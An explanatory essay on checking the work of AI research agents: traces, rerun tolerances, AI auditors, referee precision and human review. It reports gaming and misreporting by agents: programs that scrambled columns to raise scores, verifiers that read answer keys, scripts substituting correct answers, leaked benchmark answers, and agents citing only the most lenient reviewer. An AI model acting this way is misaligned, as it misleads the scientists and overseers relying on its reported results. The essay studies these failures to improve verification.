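Outsiders can follow the chain from a claim to its data and code only if the developers release it. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 of the 24 runnable systems (83%) released code, and nine (38%) released seeds or traces. The 38% is generous because releasing either seeds or traces was enough to count, and only a trace can show what else the agent tried.

As a check, Ding and colleagues had a second person classify systems. The two coders agreed more often about what a system had released than about how autonomous it was, how it had verified that its ideas were new or how it had selected its results. The release rates are therefore more reliable than the survey's other figures, such as the 38% of systems that reported any novelty check. But with only 24 systems, a single system changes a rate by about four percentage points. The sample also comes mainly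 from AI research, and the rates may differ in other fields. Some developers may have kept traces without publishing them.

### How closely should a rerun match?

Even with the full trace, an agent may not do exactly the same thing twice. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that language models can give different outputs for identical input, even with settings that should prevent this, so a second run may drop different rows or choose another test. The researchers therefore aim only for the agent's saved code to return the same result within a stated tolerance. This requires the code, the versions of the data and a description of the computing environment, which they would package with the log of the agent's actions and submit with the result.

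The right tolerance depends on the calculation. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. For the gene X ratio, which involves no random choices, a tolerance of one part in a million would be ample. A difference of 1% would mean that something other than rounding had changed the result.

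Random methods need more room. Suppose a researcher estimates a p-value by shuffling the labels of 40 patients 1,000 times and gets 0.24. The standard deviation of that estimate is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) = 0.0135

Two properly conducted runs with different random seeds could easily give 0.23 and 0.26. Fixing the seed reproduces the number exactly, but it hides how much the result depends on chance. Whoever publishes the result should state the tolerance before anyone reruns the code, because afterwards someone can always choose one wide enough to cover the difference.

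Some analysis code itself calls a language model, for example to sort doctors' notes into categories. The researcher should save the model's answers as a data file and rerun the rest of the analysis from that file. Otherwise the result may change with every run, or become impossible to reproduce when the model's provider withdraws it.

### A perfect chain to a wrong result

The p-value of 0.003 for gene X would pass every check described so far, despite the counting mistake behind it. It can be traced all the way back to its data and code, and if the report says "t-test on 24 samples", the stated method also matches the code. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore want the record to include the results of tests on the analysis itself, such as whether totals stay the same after a conversion.

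On the task of rearranging a table, one of ScientistOne's programs raised its score by scrambling the columns, the same cheat that AI-Researcher's and DeepScientist's programs used. Only one of the five AI judges flagged it, so the audit counted no violation. The score came from a real run, and running the program again gave the same result. The score's chain of evidence would have led straight to that program.

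A number can also be traceable to its source but mislabeled. In the same audit, a paper by AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had calculated this number, but it was a different quantity from the official score.

The chain stops at the data file, so it can't show what happened before someone created it. A spreadsheet with swapped labels still has a valid checksum. Documentation from the people who collected the data can help, but it is often incomplete. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a survey of 4,041 papers that describe datasets. Most explained where the data came from, but only 8% discussed the limits on generalising from the data.

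Private data restrict who can do the checking. If an assistant analyses patient records that a hospital can't release, an outsider can read the code and compare the paper with the output file, but can't rerun the analysis. The trace may be confidential too if the agent printed rows of the data while it worked. The hospital can publish the data file's checksum, so that an inspector with access can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. It can also release artificial records in the same format, which outsiders can use to test whether the code runs, but not whether the reported number is right. Someone independent of the original team has to check the number by rerunning the analysis inside the hospital.

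## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A full trace usually contains more than a scientist has time to read. An average Kosmos run, for example, executes 42,000 lines of code. A second AI system can search the whole trace and compare each claim with the records. The usefulness of its verdicts depends on the share of false claims it flags and the share of correct claims it flags by mistake.

### Fifty claims, half of them false

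Queen and colleagues tested how well AI auditors work by giving them deliberately falsified claims. The claims came from the final reports of DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent running in a loop, each of which had built a model to classify stars of varying brightness. For each system, the team made five different selections of 50 claims and had Claude models falsify 25 claims in each selection. The Claude models changed numbers, sample sizes and statements about significance. They also exaggerated effects, misdescribed methods, deleted limitations and claimed validations that had never taken place.

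The auditor received the 50 claims and the files the system had left behind. It could search and read the files but not rerun the research. It labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a flag. The auditor's settings were the same for all three systems.

As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 when it was given DiscoveryAgent's trace, which is about the score for catching 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagging one correct claim. With only the report, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67. A score of 0.268 means catching roughly four to eight of the 25 false claims, depending on the number of false alarms. The low scores aren't surprising, because a changed number usually looks as plausible as the original.

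Audits of the Kosmos and coding-agent traces scored lower than audits of DiscoveryAgent's. The drop was larger when Queen and colleagues used two other models from the GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna. Even GPT-5.6 Sol missed errors when the evidence was in the trace but hard to find:

| Trace | What the falsified claim did | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Raised the coverage of one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In another file, which the dataset summary only pointed to |
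| Kosmos | Lowered the rate of confusion between two rare classes from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, not in the main results table |
| Coding agent | Inflated the scores for rare classes | 7 of 9 | In several summaries that mixed up versions of the model |
| Coding agent | Deleted a warning that the same data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

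The deleted warning was probably the hardest to notice because there was no wrong number to look up. To catch it, an auditor had to work out from several experiments that the final score was not an independent test.

DiscoveryAgent may have done better partly because its developers ran the experiment and had designed its records for this kind of search. The falsified claims could also have been easier to spot in its report. To check this, the team had language models rate how hard each change was to spot, without knowing which system it came from. Among changes rated equally hard, auditors still caught more of those in DiscoveryAgent's claims.

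A more serious limitation is that every planted error was a mismatch between the report and the trace. Many real errors begin in the analysis, so the report matches the trace. DiscoveryAgent's faulty grouping of the "CD" genes was one such error, and an auditor could find it only by questioning the method. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well auditors detect errors in traces, not whether the science is correct.

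### Why a good checker can be wrong most of the time

Half the claims in this experiment were false. In ordinary use the share is usually lower, and this changes how often a flag is right. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Half the claims are false | 5% of the claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
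| Correct claims flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are false | 10% | 0.6% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. In the second, there are so many correct claims that even a 10% error rate produces more false alarms than there are false claims to find. If b is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims flagged and a the share of correct claims flagged, then

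precision = sb / (sb + a(1 − b))

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision much more than catching the last few errors. With 5% of the claims false, raising the detection rate s from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 32% to 34%, while lowering the false-alarm rate a from 10% to 1% increases it to 83%. An auditor that caught 24 of 25 false claims and wrongly flagged one of 25 correct ones would have a precision of 96% in the DiscoveryAgent experiment, but only 56% if 5% of the claims were false.

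A checker with a precision of 32% can still save a lot of work. Redoing all 1,000 analyses at two hours each would take 2,000 hours. Redoing only the 140 flagged ones would take 280 hours and find 45 of the 50 errors. But a researcher who deleted every flagged claim without checking would remove 95 correct ones.

The share of claims that are false varies widely with the assistant and the kind of claim. In the developers' test of Kosmos, experts refuted 21 of 102 statements. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses an AI judge's verdicts on papers written by nine research agents, which failed 469 of 2,376 integrity checks (20%). In the checks for each problem, the judge found method descriptions that did not match the code 52% of the time, untraceable numbers 38% of the time, and hard-coded values 1% of the time. If these were the true rates, a checker that catches 90% of problems and wrongly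 flags 10% of sound cases would be right in 91% of its flags for mismatches between paper and code, but in only 8% of its flags for hard-coded values.

The choice of agent mattered just as much. Mismatches between paper and code occurred in 0% of checks for the agent listed as astra-6, 16% for sol-5.6, 28% for opus-5.5 and 56% to 84% for the other six. If a checker were tested on one of those six and then used on papers by sol-5.6, a much larger share of its alarms would therefore be false.

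These rates come from an AI judge, so they include its mistakes. If the judge also caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of sound papers, a measured rate of 16% would correspond to a true rate of (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 7.5%. The 0% for astra-6 suggests the judge's false alarm rate on this criterion is below 10%, at least for well-documented papers.

### Referees that read only the manuscript

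Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, reported in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. Over 12 weeks ending in November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories ran studies in computing and published them on a shared server with their code and data. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

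One laboratory founded a journal with AI agents as editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

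If the repeated objections count as false alarms, these referees flagged 69% of broken drafts and 63% of corrected ones. If 5% of the drafts in a collection were broken, about 5.5% of the flagged ones would be, so an editor would learn almost nothing from a flag. Both rates are very uncertain because there were only 16 drafts of each kind. The repeated objections did have some basis, since the limitation was still there. An editor could use them to decide what to look at, but not to judge whether the author had dealt with the limitation.

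Maier also reports a sanity check in which judges were given text with its words scrambled. All 21 text-only judge configurations failed it. A judge that can't reliably distinguish a paper from a scrambled version of it may be responding to vocabulary or length instead of the argument.

This weakens another result from the same experiment. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with similar preprints by people, seeing the text but not the authors' names. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that agents averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well their conclusions fitted the evidence, while people averaged 7.23. Yet the agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. The 202 papers and the journal's submissions were not the same set, so both results could be right, but the high scores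 are poor evidence that the agents' conclusions were sound. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication.

### Turning criticisms into scripts

The journal's checks improved when agents looked at the code. While the referees were stopped by an interruption, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each. In one, a program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a prompt gave the tested model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to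 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor went further by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the authors' data. The results were:

| Referee's rating | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Referees who read only text could therefore suggest useful tests, but they couldn't tell which ones a paper would fail. Criticisms they rated as major were about two and a half times as likely as minor ones to overturn a conclusion. Still, 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion were rated minor, so someone who ignored all the minor ones would have missed them.

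The 49% is not the share of papers with a wrong conclusion, because referees wrote these criticisms about points they found suspicious, and several may concern one paper. A script can also contain mistakes or use a different but equally defensible method. In the second case, a conflicting result shows that the conclusion depends on the choice of method, not that the author made an error.

Other agents recomputed the main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. The guest editor's scripts instead tested whether the conclusion held up against an objection.

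*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) compares an AI checker, MechEvalAgent, with human experts. The checker runs the code of studies about the inner workings of AI models. On 30 research outputs, it caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had found and another 51 that they had missed. Many of these could be found only by running the code. In one case, the description left out a criterion for selecting data, which the checker discovered only when it tried to reproduce the result. In another, the validation code tested whether an answer was on a list instead of whether it solved the task.

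These counts also give a rough estimate of how many failures people and MechEvalAgent both missed. If all 51 extra failures were real, MechEvalAgent found 118 in total, including 67 of the 87 (77%) that people found. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were about 153 (118/0.77). People and MechEvalAgent together found 138, so both missed about 15. This estimate assumes that failures that are hard for people to find are no harder than others for MechEvalAgent. If some are hard for both, they missed more than 15.

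### No evidence of an effect is not evidence of no effect

Agents in the Society experiment were least reliable when they interpreted results. They reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of their studies, so null results were common. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated a result that was not statistically significant as proof that no effect existed.

When the six dishes in the gene X experiment are analysed correctly, the p-value is 0.18, and an agent might wrongly conclude that the drug does not affect the gene. The data can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The difference of 1.07 on the logarithmic scale has a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to 2.88, which means the drug could have reduced expression by 40% or raised it more than sevenfold.

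To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher has to decide beforehand how small is negligible, for example a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. If the whole confidence interval lies within that range, she can conclude that the drug has no meaningful effect, but six dishes are far too few to show this.

A checker could catch this mistake from the text alone, because the wording and often the p-value are in the abstract. A simple rule could flag every sentence that says "no effect" without giving an interval.

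Catching some misinterpretations did require the raw output. Agents in the same experiment plotted thousands of error messages about exceeded usage limits and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* quotes the preprint's authors, who expect stronger models to reduce coding and execution errors but lasting conclusions to still depend on people.

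### Finding errors in published papers

Checking a published paper is harder than checking 50 selected claims, because the checker has to decide where to look. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Not Search, but Scan* with ScholScan, a benchmark of 1,800 questions about 715 papers, mostly in computer science. Each question names a part of the paper or a type of problem but not the error itself. Some errors came from public reviews of rejected papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro created others by editing accepted papers so that passages contradicted each other or misrepresented a cited source. Experts discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidate questions and revised most of the rest.

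Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, 30.3 out of 100, on papers converted to plain text. With page images as input, GPT-5 did best, with 19.2. Text worked better overall, but the conversion destroyed many formulas and tables. On errors in calculations and formulas, the highest score by any model was 13.8, by GPT-5 with images; with text it scored 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, reached 56.6 on errors in data handling, such as data leakage. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

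The model had to find the error, cite the right evidence and reproduce the steps of the reasoning, and it lost points for listing other errors, so a score of 30.3 does not mean that it found 30% of the errors. One unrelated error multiplies the score by 0.90, two by 0.81, three by 0.44 and four by 0.15. This discourages models from listing everything that might be wrong. But an "unrelated" error may be real, especially in a paper that reviewers rejected, so the penalty does not measure the false-alarm rate. A checker that found the target error and four other genuine mistakes would score at most 15.

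Published papers seem to contain several errors each. Qazinform describes a Stanford-led study that used an AI tool to look for objective errors in NeurIPS papers, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures. The tool found an average of 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%.

Qazinform does not report how many of the tool's flags were wrong, and the count can't be interpreted without that figure. False alarms inflate the average and missed errors lower it. If 80% of the flags were right and the tool found 60% of all errors, the true average for 2025 would be 5.9 × 0.8/0.6, or about 7.9. The same correction would raise the 2021 average to 5.1, leaving the increase unchanged at 55%. The increase is therefore more reliable than the averages themselves, provided the tool worked equally well on papers from both years. If papers had become longer, for example,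 both real errors and false alarms would have increased.

People checked a sample of the flags from AuditOwl, which compared NeurIPS papers with their code, and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. The survey shows that many authors found the tool useful, but it is less informative than the AuditOwl check because Qazinform's report of it gives no figure for how many of the tool's comments authors had to dismiss.

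### When the author and the checker share a blind spot

Using two checkers looks like an easy way to improve on one. How much it helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones, and 5% of the claims are false:

| Rule | False claims caught | Correct claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
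| One checker | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Two independent checkers, either may flag | 99% | 19% | 22% |
| Two independent checkers, both must flag | 81% | 1% | 81% |
| Two checkers that always agree | 90% | 10% | 32% |

Requiring both checkers to flag a claim raises precision from 32% to 81% only if their mistakes are independent. If they always agree, the second checker adds cost without improving precision. Partial overlap in their mistakes also limits the benefit. If every model in a family misses the same 5% of false claims, adding more checkers from that family won't catch them.

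The same applies to an author and its checker. If both count samples instead of dishes, the checker will approve the wrong test. The checker may catch 90% of errors in general but very few of those this author makes.

Models from one family appear to share such blind spots. About two-thirds of the agents in the Society experiment ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families overlooked the same problems. A model that checks its own work is the extreme case. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 finding from the ChemCrow chemistry assistant project that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so its failure rate is out of date, but a newer model would still bring its own misconceptions to both the work and the check.

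Using a checker from another company is a sensible precaution because different model families make different choices. For example, most Claude agents measured trading volume in dollars, while almost all Codex agents counted shares. Queen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to look for errors that Claude models had inserted, but they did not give the same claims to a Claude auditor, so their experiment can't show how much using a different family helped. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they may all miss a statistical mistake that is common in published papers.

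Executable checks depend less on a model's opinion. Ding and colleagues give the example of AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). It accepts a method only if the algebra is valid, regardless of any model's judgment. Most scientific claims have no such test, and if a model writes one, the test can include the model's misconceptions.

Even a physical experiment can allow a shared mistake if the same system interprets the result. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, according to its developers. The samples were real, but critics later questioned how A-Lab had analyzed its measurements to identify them.

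### Who acts on the criticism?

A good review has little effect if the agent under review can decide which objections count. In the test where agents had six days to answer the research questions of unpublished papers, they used several AI review tools as well as their own reviewer. R&D World reports that the tools disagreed, and that the agents gave the most weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They then cited its verdict in their final reports, which is a form of selective reporting that involves reviews instead of statistical tests.

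The agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting one of the papers in ten rounds of revision. It mostly returned a "weak reject", whereas the human experts rejected the work outright. AI as Normal Technology notes that the agents also dropped their most ambitious goals on the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Nothing forced them to run a better experiment. A researcher can require that an objection stay open until a script or a new experiment has settled it, and that someone other than the author close it.

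### Testing the checker first

A laboratory can test a checker on its own material before relying on it. To estimate the share of false claims that the checker catches, researchers can plant errors in old reports. To estimate how often it raises false alarms, they need many claims that people have already verified. If a checker raises no false alarms on 30 correct claims, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct claims with no false alarms.

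Changed numbers are easy to plant in a report, but they will make a checker look better than it is, because the trace still contains the original values. Real mistakes that the laboratory has found in the same assistant's earlier analyses are a harder test, because the report and the trace agree. The test should also include corrected versions, so that a checker that repeats its objection to the corrected version does not get credit for finding the flaw.

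## Can the scientists who use these systems check them?

AI auditors can search a long trace, but the scientist who publishes the result is still responsible for it. Her main difficulty in checking it is lack of time.

### Hours of work, months of checking

An average Kosmos run includes 42,000 lines of code. Someone who could carefully read 200 lines an hour would need 210 hours, or more than five working weeks, to read them all. Mitchener and colleagues also estimated how long a person would take to do the work of such a run. At two hours for each of the 166 data analyses and 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers, the total is 332 + 375 = 707 hours, or about four months of full-time work. They present this as time saved, but a scientist who wanted to redo every step would need all 707 hours.

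*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a larger backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a research area, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 papers in optimisation and physical science, 22 of them complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. At three working days for each of the 53 items, a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. This is a rough estimate of work still to be done, and they think three days is probably too short for a careful check. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

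They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### Running the code and looking at the result

Scientists mostly check AI-written code informally. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey, in which each respondent described one task they had given an AI tool and how they had judged the result. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The figures may understate all three checks because they cover only what respondents wrote down. For example, O'Brien and colleagues did not count respondents who wrote only that they had looked at a plot as having run the code, although somebody must have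 run it to make the plot.

The respondents' confidence in their checks was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, and experienced ones did the opposite. A scientist's confidence that she has checked a result properly may therefore only reflect her trust in the tool.

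In interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists said they read generated code line by line. Others asked the model to explain it. One accepted a function he didn't know because the model "gave a good paragraph about it". Such an explanation is weak evidence that the code is correct, because a model can misinterpret the task and still describe the resulting code fluently and accurately.

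### What do analysts look at, and what do they miss?

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts check the work of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI assistant from that time. The analysts could see the code, an explanation in plain language, and the data before, during and after the analysis. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses, which contained silent errors. In one task, the assistant counted all the units customers had returned, although the question was about distinct products. In another, it listed the best-rated Nivea products but missed those under the brand name "Nivea Men".

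In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts began by asking what procedure the assistant had followed. Many turned to the data only after something looked wrong. But a procedure can look sensible even when the data would reveal a mistake. While looking through the tables, one analyst discovered that Nivea products were missing.

Relying on the assistant's procedure also led some analysts to accept wrong answers. One analyst used the assistant's explanation and code, and the original data, to work out what the result should look like. This expectation contained the assistant's mistake, so the result matched it and the analyst approved the result. It is safer to write down a rough expected answer before reading the explanation.

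The analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 checks. Even if all 34 were checks of faulty analyses, at least five faulty analyses passed without anyone noticing a problem. The conditions were favourable, because the analysts knew the assistant might be wrong and had practised on a faulty example. Each analyst checked at most four short analyses, whereas a Kosmos run contains 166.

Newer studies suggest that people and AI reviewers miss different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examines 271 problems in data analyses that human reviewers raised but four AI agents all missed. Many concerned what a statistical result meant or whether the model suited the question. Others, such as a reversed time axis, were visible in the figures. Fifteen required knowledge of the subject, for example that share prices must be adjusted when a company splits its shares.

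Human reviewers often miss problems in the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, several expert scientists commented that AI reviewers had found faults in the code that the human reviewers had missed. However, *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Brodeur and colleagues in which teams led by AI, using models that are now old, were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors.

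Experts also disagree with one another. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agreement between pairs of trained reviewers averaged 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One expert's approval is therefore limited evidence that an analysis is sound.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors. They took an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on protein mutations and had AI agents write it up as a paper. Language models then proposed 75 false changes to the paper. The team removed duplicates and changes that were either easy to spot or almost impossible to find in the time available, which left 36.

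Eight machine-learning researchers reviewed the altered paper, with a self-timed limit of one hour. Queen and colleagues randomly assigned four of them to work with only the paper and the code. These four could search the code for keywords but not use AI tools. The other four also had the trace and an audit agent that could answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | With trace and audit agent |
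|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer, on average | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The share of findings that were correct may be higher than 42%, because the other findings may include real problems that nobody planted. Reviewers could also correct the agent. When it reported a numerical error, one reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the numbers, and the agent withdrew its objection.

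Even with the agent's help, the average reviewer found fewer than a tenth of the 36 errors. The AI auditor that scored 0.965 on its own had an easier task, because it received a list of claims, while the reviewers had to decide which of the paper's statements to question.

The difference between the groups is large, but the experiment had only eight reviewers, four with the agent and four without. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so even if every reviewer with the agent had outperformed every reviewer without it, an exact two-sided test based on their ranking would give p = 2/70, or about 0.03. Counting the 54 findings as independent results would overstate the evidence, just as counting samples instead of dishes would.

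The study also covered only one project, and its planted errors contradicted the code or the logs, as in the automated test. Because the first group could not use AI, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from DiscoveryAgent's records. An ordinary coding agent with access to the same code might have helped nearly as much, and a third group using one would have tested this.

### What can 30 correct claims show?

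A scientist who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of a system's claims is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen claims all turn out to be right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 9.5% and she checks 30 claims, this chance is 0.905³⁰, or 5%. Thirty correct claims therefore rule out only error rates above 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Lower limits require much larger samples:

| Claims checked, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out | Time at two hours per claim |
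|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 118 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 598 hours |

If one of the 30 claims is wrong, the limit rises from 9.5% to about 15%. It also rises if her checks are unreliable. If she finds no errors in the 30 claims but would recognise only half of the wrong ones, the limit is 19%.

The table applies when the sample is a small part of a large collection. If a report has only 50 claims, she learns more from checking 30. A random sample of 30 would miss every wrong claim 5.8% of the time if three of the 50 were wrong, and 2.1% of the time if four were. If all 30 are correct, she can therefore be 95% confident that no more than three of the remaining 20 are wrong.

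A low error rate doesn't make a whole report correct. If each of 50 claims is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077

or about 8%. On average, 2.5 of the claims will be wrong. In practice, errors tend to occur together, because one swapped label can spoil every result that uses the same file. With the same average error rate, a fully correct report is then more likely, but a bad report contains more errors.

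### Which claims should come first?

Suppose the main conclusion depends on four of the 50 claims. In the gene X experiment, the four might be that the labels match the dishes, the values are logarithms, the test counts dishes as independent results, and the assistant tested only this gene. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, there is an 81% chance that all four are right, and almost a one-in-five chance that at least one is wrong.

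Checking these four claims takes eight hours, at two hours each. Checking a random sample of 30 claims takes 60 hours, and the sample includes all four only 12% of the time. The scientist should therefore check the four first and stop if one fails, because the rest of the report may no longer matter.

But she can't judge how reliable the other 46 claims are from these four, because she didn't choose the four at random. She may also have misjudged which claims matter. The number of rows after a join seems like a minor detail, but 160 rows for 40 patients would mean that the p-value is wrong. A random sample might include such details, and it is the only part of her check that she can use to estimate the error rate of the rest.

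She should draw the sample from as many different analyses as possible, because checking thirty claims from three notebooks may tell her little more than three independent checks would. If the report contains both calculations and interpretations, she should sample them separately, because Kosmos was less accurate in its interpretations than in its data analyses.

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose sampling on a larger scale. Experts in a field would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers had accepted and publish the error rate. They would repeat the audit whenever the models changed, since an old error rate may not apply to a new model.

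### Should scientists steer the work or review it afterwards?

Between rounds, a scientist using DiscoveryAgent can question the audit agent about the results so far, then select, edit or replace the next hypothesis. The agents then test it without further supervision. A biologist who worked this way compared it to supervising a new graduate student. The system carried out well-defined analyses competently, but its first hypotheses often needed substantial editing. It also tended to run many statistical tests and emphasise the ones that passed strict thresholds.

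Intervening early can help because later work builds on earlier mistakes, and because an expert can recognise an unpromising direction before the agents spend days on it. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery, a system that generates and tests hypotheses, gave cancer researchers results that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once the researchers contributed their knowledge.

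The best experimental evidence for human checkpoints comes from economics and social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran two versions of a research system 100 times each. In one version, a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for separating cause from correlation, and the final publication. Critical failures occurred in 16% of runs with these approvals and 72% of runs without them.

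This difference can't be attributed to the human decisions alone, because the version with checkpoints also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the estimates, while in the other version a language model wrote that code. A further 80 runs suggested that both changes helped. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much time or attention people gave to each decision. Even with the checkpoints, 35% of runs lacked a credible strategy for identifying causes, so a run could avoid a critical failure and still not support a causal claim.

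On DiscoveryAgent's protein task, the steered version's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the laboratory measurements, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous version. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions also differed in their models and budgets. Mistakes can still go unnoticed when a scientist is steering, as happened with DiscoveryAgent's faulty grouping of the "CD" genes.

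Kosmos takes the other approach and finishes its run before anyone reviews its reports. This takes less of the scientist's time during the run and lets the system explore directions she might have rejected too soon. It also keeps her preferences out of the intermediate decisions. A scientist who chooses each new hypothesis after seeing the last result can steer the analysis towards the answer she expects, much as the agents with assigned beliefs did.

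Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that people shouldn't try to review everything that agents produce. They warn that if careers depended on the number of reviews, people would approve work they hadn't read, and others couldn't tell from a signature whether a review had taken place. They propose that each field decide which kinds of result it accepts on machine checks and AI review, and which need a person's judgement. Agents had found and corrected every known error in Gusev and Bernal Neira's own collection before any person looked at it. However, nobody had independently reviewed the same material, so this doesn't show how many errors the agents missed. Much of the work was mathematical, and some of the results had formal proofs, which a claim about a dataset can't have.

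When scientists review a system's work only at the end, they can also leave much of the checking to referees. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah has proposed that journals and conferences inspect the logs and code behind AI-generated research. This would make it harder to hide discarded experiments, but volunteer referees have even less time to read the logs and code than the scientists who started the runs.

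A laboratory can combine the two approaches. The scientist can approve the question, the data and the main analysis before the agents see any results, and let the agents work alone until the next major decision. A colleague who took no part in those choices can then check the claims the conclusion depends on, along with a random sample of the rest.
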